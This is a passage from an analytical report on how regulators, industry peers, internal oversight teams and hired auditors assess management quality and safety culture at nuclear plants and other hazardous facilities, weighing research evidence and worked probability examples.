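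The new threshold for management grades is also easier to defend for banks than a similar one is for nuclear plants. When supervisors close a failing bank, they typically sell it to another bank that takes over all the deposits. The average failure costs the deposit insurance fund 23 cents for every dollar of the bank's assets, a large but bearable loss. Under its 2026 screening rule, the NRC similarly disregards most problems until they have had an "actual impact", but a nuclear regulator has no comparable way to limit the harm if it acts too late.

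## Can management quality be measured well enough to predict safety?

Serious accidents are much rarer than bank failures, so a clean record is weak evidence of good management. A short calculation shows how weak.

### What different kinds of evidence are worth

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative and do not describe any real industry. Suppose that a well-managed operator has a major accident once in 10,000 years on average, and a poorly managed one once in 1,000 years. A regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular operator is poorly managed. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising that suspicion:

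new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if management is poor ÷ chance of the evidence if management is good)

A 20% chance that management is poor means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The chance of ten years without a major accident is e^(−0.01), or 99.0%, under poor management and e^(−0.001), or 99.9%, under good management. Ten such years therefore multiply the odds by 0.990 ÷ 0.999, or 0.991, which lowers the chance that management is poor from 20% to 19.9%. Halving the odds would take about 770 years without a major accident.

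A count of precursor events, such as leaks and small fires, can move the suspicion much further. Suppose a good operator has one a year and a poor operator three. If events happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing n of them when the average is m is:

e^(−m) × m^n ÷ n!

Over two years, the good operator averages 2 leaks and the poor one 6. Six leaks have a 1.2% chance of occurring under good management and a 16.1% chance under poor management, so seeing six raises the probability that management is poor to 77%. With four leaks it would be only 27%, so a difference of two leaks changes the result considerably.

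The calculation also assumes that both operators report everything. If the poor operator reports only a third of its events, both will report about one a year, and six reports will leave the suspicion of poor management at 20%. If it reports only a sixth, the same six reports will lower that suspicion to 1%. A regulator who counts reports without knowing what share of events is reported can therefore mistake a poor operator for a good one.

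Direct assessment can take the same test. Suppose assessors correctly identify 70% of poor operators and clear 80% of good ones. The chance that a bad verdict is right is:

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.14 ÷ 0.30 = 47%

Among 100 operators, 20 would be poorly managed. The assessors would catch 14 of them, miss 6 and wrongly condemn 16 good ones.

| Evidence | Chance if management is poor | Chance if management is good | Suspicion afterwards (from 20%) |
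|---|---|---|---|
| No major accident in ten years | 99.0% | 99.9% | 19.9% |
| One major accident in ten years | 1.0% | 0.1% | 71% |
| Six precursor events in two years | 16.1% | 1.2% | 77% |
| Assessors judge management poor | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Assessors judge management good | 30% | 80% | 9% |

On these numbers, an assessment is weaker evidence than a good count of precursor events but much stronger evidence than a clean accident record. Regulators can also make an assessment before any precursor events occur. But the 70% and 80% are invented, and the case for direct assessment depends on the real figures.

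### The search for measurable factors

From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, the NRC funded research into which features of an organisation are associated with safe operation. The first team came from Battelle, a research contractor that ran the Pacific Northwest Laboratory. In *Organizational Analysis and Safety for Utilities with Nuclear Power Plants*, Osborn, Olson and colleagues (1983) used the general literature on organisations to model how a utility might affect the safety of its plants. The team concentrated on formal structure, partly because it could get most of the data from public records. It counted the levels of management and the units at each level, and recorded how far up the hierarchy operations, maintenance and engineering came under one manager.

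The results were hard for regulators to use. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture* (2002), a review of this research, plants with more levels of management had more hardware failures and were less reliable, but complied better with regulations. Reactor operators' examination scores were not significantly related to the number of reported events caused by staff errors. A regulator could hardly tell a utility to remove a layer of managers if this might reduce hardware failures but worsen compliance.

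The work went on for about ten years. *Organization and Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (Marcus, Nichols and colleagues, 1990) proposed that management affects safety through intermediate results, including efficiency, compliance, quality and innovation. *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, 1992) looked for factors that influenced several safety-related indicators over time. One of the later reports concluded that its theory was effective at predicting "safety-related performance". This performance consisted of indicators such as reported events and violations, and nobody had established how closely these tracked the risk of a serious accident.

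In the National Academies' *Organizational Aspects of the Nuclear Industry* (1988), an expert panel called for more research. It was confident that researchers could study how management affects safety, and wanted them to prioritise organisational design and culture. The NRC turned to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which looked at how people actually worked.

Haber, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Influence of Organizational Factors on Performance Reliability* (1991), describe Brookhaven's first three instruments:

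- a functional analysis, in which researchers used documents, interviews and observation to work out how work flowed through the plant
- a behavioural observation, in which they followed managers and recorded what they did and whom they spoke to
- a culture survey of the staff

The researchers first tried the instruments at a fossil-fuel power station, because the NRC did not want to appear to be using the results to judge a plant it licensed. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, they then watched 22 managers and supervisors for ten half-hour periods each, sorted what they saw into 37 kinds of behaviour, and collected 516 completed surveys.

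Brookhaven and its university partners eventually settled on 20 organisational factors:

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Administrative knowledge | Coordination of work, formalisation, organisational knowledge, roles and responsibilities |
| Communications | External, between departments, within departments |
| Culture | Organisational culture, ownership, safety culture, time urgency |
| Decision-making | Centralisation, goal prioritisation, organisational learning, problem identification, resource allocation |
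| Human resources | Performance evaluation, personnel selection, technical knowledge, training |

*Organizational processes and nuclear power plant safety* describes four tools for assessing these factors: a staff survey, a structured interview, a yes-or-no checklist for observers, and rating scales that define their points with examples of behaviour. An assessor rating "problem identification" would choose the description closest to what people at the plant did, instead of picking a number between 1 and 5.

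These tools were sensible, but the researchers never properly tested whether they could predict safety. The NRC review found that data collection seemed to cover only two nuclear plants and one fossil-fuel plant. Brookhaven had also picked the nuclear plants for their excellent safety records, so comparing the two couldn't show what distinguishes good plants from bad ones. Haber and colleagues acknowledged this and listed the link between management and safety among the questions they had not settled.

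Brookhaven later collected far more survey data from US Department of Energy sites. Haber and Shurberg, in *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Versus Non-Nuclear Organization*, compared 7,283 responses from nine of these sites and found that staff at nuclear sites rated attention to safety and communication more highly than staff at non-nuclear sites did. They did not compare the scores with accidents or other safety results, which left open whether the scores could predict safety.

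### Why the risk models disappointed

The NRC also wanted to include management in its calculations of accident risk. A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a reactor core will melt by combining the chances of equipment failures and human errors. In principle, both should be more likely at a badly managed plant. Several failures may also occur at once, because the same careless planning can disable an otherwise unrelated pump and battery.

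Haber and colleagues tried this on an existing model of the Oconee nuclear plant:

1. They invented ratings on five factors, such as communication and decision-making, for four groups of staff.
2. Experienced people from a utility judged how much each factor mattered. A computer program combined these weights with the ratings to give each group an index, on which 1 meant that success was most likely.
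3. The researchers took a highest and a lowest plausible probability for each human error, and used the index to choose a value between them:

new probability = lowest × (highest ÷ lowest)^(1 − index)

The operations staff scored 0.90 and the maintenance staff 0.15. If the probability of an error could range from 0.001 to 0.1, this formula would give 0.0016 for operations and 0.050 for maintenance, a thirtyfold difference.

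The estimated frequency of core melt fell by 8% when the researchers adjusted only the errors people make before an accident starts, and by 95% when they adjusted every human error in the model. Management might therefore hardly matter or matter more than almost anything else, depending on which errors the modellers chose to adjust. The researchers used invented data and presented the exercise only as a demonstration. Real ratings would not have solved the main problem, because nobody had measured how much error rates change when a department's communication improves.

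Ghosh (2005), in *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, explains why predicting safety from management quality is harder than modelling hardware. Human failures are not random, and depend heavily on the situation and on people's information, training and stress. An average error rate for a department omits most of these factors.

Other researchers tried to reduce the number of things to measure. Weil and Apostolakis argued in 1999 that six of the 20 factors would be enough for their method of analysing how work gets done. In a study for Sweden's nuclear regulator, experts cut 78 possible indicators to five, including the ratio of corrective to preventive maintenance and the rate of problems with a repeated root cause. Both lists are plausible places for an inspector to look, but the Swedish study used expert opinion in place of missing data.

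This makes it easier to understand why the NRC abandoned this research. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* adds that the assessments were expensive as well as intrusive.

### Did the simple indicators do better?

To test the performance indicators it adopted instead, the NRC compared them with its earlier ratings of 17 reactors, which included superior, average and declining plants and some on the Watch List. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020) reports that the indicators could generally separate poor plants from superior ones but were less effective for average plants. Some plants had received poor ratings because of design faults and other problems that no indicator covered.

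One of the four reactors in the "average" group was Davis-Besse, where workers found the corroded reactor lid a few years later.

The comparison was also doubtful because the ratings came from the senior managers' meetings, which the NRC's consultants had called highly subjective. Agreement with those ratings could have meant that the indicators reflected poor safety, or only that they reflected the agency's opinions. The NRC had demanded much stronger proof from the organisational researchers, who would have struggled to get their instruments accepted with evidence from 17 reactors and the NRC's own earlier views. The indicators did have the advantage that anyone could check the count.

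### What culture surveys predict

The best test of a culture measure in the nuclear industry used a 2010 survey by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US industry's own oversight body. The survey drew usable answers from 2,876 people at 63 of the 65 sites then operating in the country. Staff rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) averaged the answers for each site and compared the averages with the site's performance in 2010 and 2011.

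A correlation of 0 means that two measures are unrelated, and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises. Negative correlations are expected here because sites with better survey scores should have fewer problems. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure of performance | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
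| Workers' allegations to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Findings with a cross-cutting aspect | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Column in the Action Matrix | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Where staff described a better safety culture, performance was better on most measures, and for several of these the performance came after the survey. This pattern is too consistent to be chance. Injuries had no significant relationship with the survey in either year, which fits the experience of companies like BP, which controlled injuries well but managed the risk of explosions poorly.

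The 2010 column is the weaker evidence. The survey ran from June to August, so some of that year's shutdowns had already happened, and people who had just lived through one may have rated their managers lower as a result. The 2011 column avoids this problem, but Morrow and colleagues did not test whether the survey predicted 2011 performance better than 2010 performance did. Plants with problems in 2010 may still have had them in 2011. In that case the survey was measuring the plants' condition at the time, which the NRC could already see.

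The correlations for individual parts of the survey were also unstable. Staff ratings of training had a correlation of −0.46 with shutdowns in 2010, the strongest for any part of the survey, but −0.09 the following year. Together, all nine parts of the survey explained 39% of the variation in the next year's allegations, 15% for chemical impurities and none for Action Matrix columns, after adjusting for the number of parts.

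A correlation of −0.30 is useful but modest. If survey scores and later performance both follow bell curves, about a third of the plants in the worst fifth on the survey would also be in the worst fifth for performance the next year, compared with a fifth of plants picked at random. By the same arithmetic, an assessor would need a correlation of about 0.7 to catch 70% of poor operators and clear 80% of good ones. The comparison is rough, because poor performance in one year isn't the same as poor management, but it suggests that the illustrative assessor is much better than a survey alone.

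### Evidence from other industries

Researchers elsewhere usually study safety climate, meaning what workers say in a survey about the priority of safety where they work. A meta-analysis pools the results of many such studies. Morrow and colleagues summarise three, and the correlations, leaving out the signs, are close to their own:

| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Average correlation with accidents or injuries |
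|---|---|---|
| Clarke (2006) | 25 that looked back at earlier accidents | 0.22 |
| Clarke (2006) | 6 that followed workers forward | 0.35 |
| Christian and colleagues (2009) | 6 | 0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues (2010) | 11 | 0.24 |

In Clarke's result, the relationship was stronger when the accidents came after the survey, which counts against the idea that it arises only because accidents worsen people's opinions. However, six studies are not many, and all these averages were adjusted upward to correct for imperfect measurement. Correlations with safe behaviour were higher, from 0.43 to 0.61, but workers reported their own behaviour. People who want to give a good impression tend to do so in both halves of a questionnaire, which can inflate the correlation.

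The two chemical industry studies that the NRC review considered its best empirical evidence have the same weakness, because both relied on accidents that workers reported themselves. Donald and Canter surveyed workers at ten plants owned by one company and found that nine of their ten attitude scales were related to accident rates. Lee found the same for 16 of 19 attitudes at the Sellafield nuclear reprocessing plant in England.

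Studies that followed organisations over time had mixed results:

- Mearns and colleagues studied 13 offshore installations. The correlations pointed the right way but were not significant, and they were weaker in the second year.
- Neal and Griffin followed work groups for five years. A group's climate affected how motivated people were to work safely, which affected their behaviour, and behaviour predicted the next year's accidents. Climate did not predict the accidents directly.
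- Zohar found that climate predicted minor injuries over five months in one manufacturing company.

None of these studies had major accidents as the outcome. The pooled research supports the view that management's attitude to safety affects how often people get hurt, but it doesn't show that a survey can identify which plant will have a major accident.

Newer nuclear work has done more to improve the questionnaires than to test them. ONR's *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* describes the six-dimension model behind the British survey that ONR encourages operators to use. The researchers built the model from earlier literature and ten expert interviews. EFCOG (2023), a guide for US Energy Department contractors, compares one contractor's surveys from 2017 and 2020 with its performance indicators and reports some significant correlations. Because the comparison covers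 only one contractor and two surveys, almost anything else that changed in those three years could explain the correlations.

### Would two assessors agree?

Assessors can agree on several kinds of judgement, and the research mostly covers the easier ones. At Diablo Canyon, trained observers watching the same manager classified the behaviour the same way more than 80% of the time. That is good agreement about what the manager did, but whether the behaviour was good for safety is a separate judgement.

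Experts also agree fairly well on general principles. Davis, Lawton and colleagues (1986), in *A Qualitative Indicator System for Assessing Utility Management Practices and Performance*, turned 25 consultants' audits of electricity, gas, water and telephone companies into yes-or-no questions for Ohio's utility regulator. At first look, they found the consultants remarkably consistent about what counted as accepted practice. But auditors who agree that a company should have a clear maintenance policy may still disagree about whether a particular policy is clear.

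The overall verdict matters most to an operator. The best evidence on such verdicts comes from banks, where the result depends partly on which examiner does the assessment.

Surveys avoid the assessor's opinion but have a similar problem, because colleagues disagree about their shared workplace. Morrow and colleagues' statistics imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual answers came from differences between sites. The site scores were still fairly stable because there were 46 people per site on average, but with 16 people, about half of the variation in site scores would be due to chance. ONR suggests 16 interviews as a rough guide for a targeted assessment. Unlike a survey, an interviewer can ask follow-up questions and check the answers against documents, but a regulator should still be wary of ranking sites on so few interviews.

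### Hindsight and rehearsed answers

The hindsight that could bias the NRC's assessors at Column 4 plants also affects much of the literature. The NRC review quotes Lee as saying that there is plenty of evidence on safety culture "if we make the indirect assumption" that plants with few accidents have good cultures. Evidence that depends on this assumption can't show that good culture prevents accidents.

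*Safety culture management* describes an attempt by Brookhaven in the 1990s to rate plants on the organisational factors using the NRC's existing inspection and evaluation reports. This was inexpensive and unintrusive, but the inspectors who wrote the reports knew each plant's reputation, so the ratings could easily have just repeated it.

In the earlier calculation, the regulator's suspicion stands at 77% after six precursor events. A bad verdict from assessors who know nothing about the events would raise it to 92%. If the assessors reached that verdict because they had read about the events, the suspicion should stay at 77%. A regulator who didn't realise this would wrongly raise it to 92%.

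Rehearsed answers cause the opposite error by making poor operators look good. Even when little was at stake, people gave the answers they were supposed to give. In the 2010 survey, statements about personal responsibility, such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", scored 6.54 out of 7 on average. Nearly everyone agreed, so the answers were largely unrelated to how the plants performed.

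At Diablo Canyon, departments rated the danger of their own work differently but gave the importance of safety the same high score. Haber and colleagues took this as a sign of a strong, shared safety culture, but it may equally mean that everyone knew which answer was expected. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* gives some support to the second reading, because a specialised safety culture scale at a nuclear plant did not distinguish groups that the researchers expected to differ.

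If a regulator attached penalties to the answers, companies would have more reason to coach their staff. Suppose that coaching cut the share of poorly managed operators that assessors catch from 70% to 40%. A bad verdict would then be right 33% of the time instead of 47%, and an operator with a good verdict would have a 16% chance of being poorly managed. The published correlations come from surveys with no penalties attached, so they probably overstate how well the same questions would work in enforcement.

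### Was measurement the right thing to demand?

Critics of the NRC argue that it ended useful research by insisting on numbers. They are right about the numbers for risk models, because a regulator can ask a plant manager why nobody told the night shift about a broken valve without knowing how much bad communication adds to the frequency of core melt.

The requirement for significant correlations was also hard to meet with so few sites. If the true correlation between a culture measure and next year's performance is 0.30, a study of 63 sites has about a one-in-three chance of missing it. If the true correlation is 0.20, the study will probably miss it. The United States had only 65 operating sites in 2010, so even a flawless survey of all of them could easily have been inconclusive. A null result from 13 offshore installations or two nuclear plants is very weak evidence against a correlation.

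Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes another use for such methods. A department at a nuclear plant seemed to have a culture problem and used a survey to get people talking about it. For that purpose, the survey only has to raise good questions. Morrow and colleagues warn that a survey isn't a full assessment of culture, and that nobody has established what score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one.

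Qualitative judgements need testing too, and critics go too far if they mean otherwise. An assessor who writes in prose can still be wrong about a plant, and someone can count how often. If a bad verdict is right 47% of the time, an extra inspection is worthwhile as long as catching a poor operator is worth at least a little more than twice the cost of the inspection. But a fine based on the same verdict would fall on a well-managed operator 53% of the time.

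If a regulator sent two teams separately to the same sites to see whether their ratings agreed, it could also test whether the ratings were right. It would need to include some sound sites, withhold the sites' event records from both teams and seal the ratings. After a few years, it could compare the ratings with precursor events and equipment failures, and check whether they had predicted anything that the earlier event records had not. A single country may have too few nuclear sites for this, but regulators could pool their results or start with chemical plants, which are more numerous.

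## Who should make the assessment: regulator, peers or paid auditors?

Whatever method assessors use, their verdicts depend partly on who hires them, who pays them and who reads the results. An operator can assess its own management, invite other operators to do it, hire a private auditor or leave it to the regulator. The regulator has legal powers and doesn't depend on the operator for business, but many regulators worry that judging management would weaken the operator's sense of responsibility.

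### Does judging managers mean taking over their job?

People who hold this view argue that an operator's staff see problems first, so safety depends on managers who act without waiting for instructions. Because the regulator controls the licence, if it criticises the way a company is run, managers will adopt whatever arrangement it seems to prefer, and after a few years they will be running the company to please the inspector. They will put off changes until they know the regulator's opinion, and point to it after an accident. The regulator will also be slow to criticise an arrangement it helped shape.

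Senior regulators from several countries share the IAEA's concern about diluting the operator's responsibility. Their guidance, collected in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Improving Nuclear Regulation* (2009), warns that a regulator who steps in too early may pre-empt improvements that the operator was about to make. In a later foreword, the agency's director-general, William Magwood, asks whether it helps safety if licensees do nothing until the regulator has decided.

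One reply is that the objection applies at least as strongly to detailed equipment rules, which specify exactly what an operator must do. An inspector who tells a board that technicians have stopped reporting overdue work leaves the board to decide how to fix the problem.

Another reply is that some operators had already stopped exercising their responsibility. Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes nine cases since the mid-1990s in which the NRC pressed plant owners about their safety culture. The owners had all the NRC's information and much more, but acted only after the NRC intervened. Even then, the NRC often left someone else to diagnose the problem. For example, it let the Davis-Besse plant restart in 2004 on condition that the owner hired an independent firm to assess safety culture there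 every year for at least five years.

Lochbaum calls these interventions successful and lasting, which is too generous. Several of the plants later had safety problems, which he sets aside because they came from causes such as poor maintenance and deficient procedures. But poor maintenance is often a symptom of a weak culture. Browns Ferry, which isn't among his cases, got worse despite repeated NRC warnings.

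The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024) draws on nearly 50 interviews with experienced staff of regulators and licensees in 13 countries. The interviewees largely agreed that operators take more responsibility when the relationship is open and respectful and both sides focus on learning. The agency recommends this approach for operators with a mature safety culture and a more prescriptive one where circumstances require it. These findings are practitioners' opinions, and nobody has tested whether plants have fewer accidents when a regulator judges their managers.

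On this evidence, the objection is a good reason for a regulator to be careful about how it uses its opinion of management, but a much weaker reason not to form one. The regulator can ask the board for an explanation and a plan rather than supply its own.

### The operator's own checks

Self-assessment covers everything an operator does to find its own weaknesses. The people who run the work do most of it, and they may not notice their own bad habits or may not want to report them. Nuclear companies therefore also have an internal regulator, an oversight team outside the chain of command.

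The Safety Directors Forum (2024), a group of senior executives from Britain's nuclear industry, describes how to set up an independent oversight team in *The UK Nuclear Industry Good Practice Guide To: Independent Oversight*. The chair or chief executive should endorse a written mandate that lets the team go anywhere, speak to anyone and look at anything it needs. The mandate should also cover funding decisions that could significantly affect safety, and give the team a way to raise a problem above its own managers.

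At the invented chemical plant with the growing maintenance backlog, a team like this could have compared the refused staffing requests with the forms that the deputy signed in batches, then reported directly to the board, bypassing the executives who refused the requests. An outside inspector probably would not have made the connection so soon.

The weakness is that the company employs the team and writes its mandate, which can put some areas off limits. The forum also tells oversight teams that there is no point in pushing a company towards excellence if it only aims to comply with the law. This advice is realistic, but it means the team will not demand much of an unambitious board.

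A regulator can judge the operator's checks without repeating them all. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists signs of weak self-assessment, including managers who don't want to hear bad news, superficial reviews, and outsiders who regularly find problems first. An inspector could test for the last sign by listing the 20 most serious problems at a site over two years and asking who found each one. If the operator found 15 of them before anything failed, its checks are probably working, but if 15 came to light through inspectors, visitors or equipment failures, the regulator should rely on those checks much less. The inspector can also check whether the directors received a few of the operator's self-assessment reports and what they did about them.

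According to the forum, good internal oversight lets regulators supervise an operator less closely and spend less time on low-level tasks. The forum counts a drop in regulatory findings as one sign that an internal oversight team is working well. But findings also fall when a regulator inspects less, as happened at the NRC, so a regulator that has reduced its supervision needs another way to notice that the team has stopped raising problems.

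### Peers who keep each other's secrets

US nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, shortly after the presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The companies also had a selfish reason to watch one another, since an accident at any plant would hurt them all.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A typical team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that visit only. They spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more weeks reviewing their findings.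 They watched operators in simulator exercises and examined maintenance, training, safety culture and how the plant corrected its own problems.

Each site then received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of the grades were 1s, 40–50% were 2s, and 10–15% were 3s or 4s. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president revealed the grades in a private room with only the 26 utility chief executives present. Any chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and did not mention the others.

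The grades also affected utilities' insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer for the industry, could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies, and it charged sites with top grades lower premiums. NEIL insures essentially all US nuclear utility property, according to the rating agency AM Best (quoted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024), so a utility would struggle to find cover elsewhere. NEIL also required utilities to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight.

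INPO otherwise showed its results only to chief executives and site managers. When it shared a lesson with the rest of the industry, it removed the site's name. This secrecy helps people be candid. A maintenance manager might admit to a visitor from another plant that crews sometimes sign for checks they haven't done, but would probably keep quiet if the remark could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The visitor also knows the work well enough to recognise an evasive answer.

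This candour has a drawback for the public, because people who live near a plant can't find out that its grade has dropped, and independent researchers can't check whether low grades predict trouble. The NRC was better informed because INPO met it four times a year to discuss trends and notified it of serious problems at particular plants.

INPO's supporters point to the industry's record, but it can't show how much INPO contributed, because the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout and their owners were gaining experience. INPO's chief executive told the commission that a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the 1980s and that the average was zero by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

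The Peach Bottom case made INPO's reputation, but it also shows how much INPO depended on the NRC. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Pennsylvania plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response, so it sent letters and scheduled more inspections. Eventually the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then convened a panel that condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO's criticism helped to remove them, but only after more than three years and a government order.

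The oil spill commission concluded that peers should supplement a regulator and never replace it. It cited a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. The agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008. The commission also thought that oil companies would find it hard to copy in full the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's peer-review body. Oil companies used more varied technology than nuclear utilities and might not want competitors to see it. Their executives also wanted assurance that cooperating on safety wouldn't expose them to antitrust claims.

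### What a regulator brings

A regulator can demand documents, order work to stop and publish its reasons. But it usually can't pay what the industry pays, and the oil spill commission doubted that government would ever match offshore companies' expertise. INPO avoided this problem by matching industry salaries and borrowing staff.

*The Safety Culture of the Regulator* (McBride, 2021) describes a cheaper way for regulators to learn. The scheme sends new inspectors to work for a week or two at a nuclear site outside their own territory, sometimes including a night shift in the control room. McBride, an ONR inspector, also recommends that regulators consider a formal qualification for people who assess safety culture.

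The closeness that helps inspectors understand an industry can also lead to capture, where a regulator starts to put the industry's interests ahead of the public's. McBride summarises a congressional investigation into the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It found that the FAA had delegated too much of its certification work to Boeing and that senior FAA managers had gone against their own technical experts to support Boeing's business interests. Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA didn't pass on important safety information because no rule required them to.

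Judging management might make regulatory capture easier. It is much harder to prove that an inspector was wrong to call a weak board "improving" after a friendly meeting than to show that the inspector ignored a cracked pipe, which someone else can still find. But capture can also happen when standards are specific. According to Lochbaum, the NRC knew that the Millstone plant was moving used fuel in unsafe ways and tolerated it until the agency's own inspector general identified the violations.

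A regulator's own culture also affects how well it can judge anyone else's. At Davis-Besse in 2003, 7% of workers told the NRC that they couldn't raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Lochbaum reports that in 2015, 13% of NRC staff said they couldn't disclose a suspected violation of a law or rule without fear of reprisal, up from 8% in 2010. The questions were different, so the figures don't prove that the NRC was worse than the plant. The NRC's figure is still worrying, because inspectors need to be able to disagree openly with a senior official's good opinion of a plant manager.

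Clear authority also matters, because even a correct judgement of an operator's management is of little use if nobody knows who should act on it. McBride cites the IAEA's finding that several Japanese bodies shared nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident, and that it wasn't fully clear which of them could issue binding instructions without delay.

An operator may also challenge the regulator in court, where a finding that its directors are complacent is hard to defend. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency advises regulators to evaluate the outward signs of a culture and the quality of work, not the culture itself. A regulator that follows this advice will have stronger evidence for its decisions, but it will again be relying partly on inference.

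### Auditors chosen by the company they audit

Private auditors can bring expertise that a regulator lacks, but an auditor who gives a bad report may lose the client. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state regulator.

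The scheme had plenty of safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could ban them for false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while an audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, should have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

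Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator at 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
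3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

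Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements, or whether higher pay would have worked without either. The cleaner air and water also depended on a regulator willing to punish plants for bad readings.

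Many people can die when a company certifies an unsafe structure as safe. In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The German company TÜV SÜD had confirmed the dam's safety four months earlier. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had reported drainage problems in March 2018, and its employees noticed during an inspection that the dam did not meet the required stability factor. According to the same account, they then switched to a faulty method of calculation and declared the dam stable.

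The SEC (2022) sued the dam's owner, Vale, alleging that it had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent certificates since 2016, while telling investors that all its dams were certified as stable. Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022) reports that Vale denied the allegations. Munich prosecutors said in May 2026 that they expected to finish investigating TÜV SÜD's role by early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

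If the account is right, the auditors had enough access and expertise to find the problem, but not enough independence to refuse the certificate. In that case, the certificate was worse than no audit, because people outside the company could take it as proof of safety. One disaster can't show how often this happens, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that it isn't rare when companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who wanted to please a client could inflate an assessment of its leadership even more easily than a stability factor, which another engineer can recalculate.

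### Which weaknesses can be designed away?

The table compares the four assessors, based on these cases.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Expertise | Publicity | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own oversight team | Widest, if the mandate allows it | Weak, because the company employs it | Knows the plant best | Usually none | Can only appeal to the board |
| Industry peers | Wide, and people may speak freely | Moderate, because the companies control the organisation but share the damage from an accident | High | None outside the industry, except to the regulator | Peer pressure and insurance costs |
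| Regulator | A legal right to look, but people choose their words | Strong unless the industry captures it | Often short of specialists | Can publish its reasons | Strong where it has a legal basis |
| Auditor hired by the operator | Whatever the client allows | Weak, because the client can replace it | Can be high | Often only a certificate | Can only refuse the certificate |

The paid auditor's dependence on the client is the easiest weakness to fix. The regulator can collect the fees from operators, choose the auditor and have someone else repeat part of the work. In Gujarat, these changes improved the reports of existing auditors.

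Repeating an audit is harder for management than for pollution, because a second team can measure the true level of pollution but there is no agreed true value for leadership. If auditors earned a bonus for matching another team's overall verdict, both teams might base their verdicts on the plant's reputation. It would be safer to have the second team check the facts behind the verdict, such as how many safety tests managers postponed without giving a reason.

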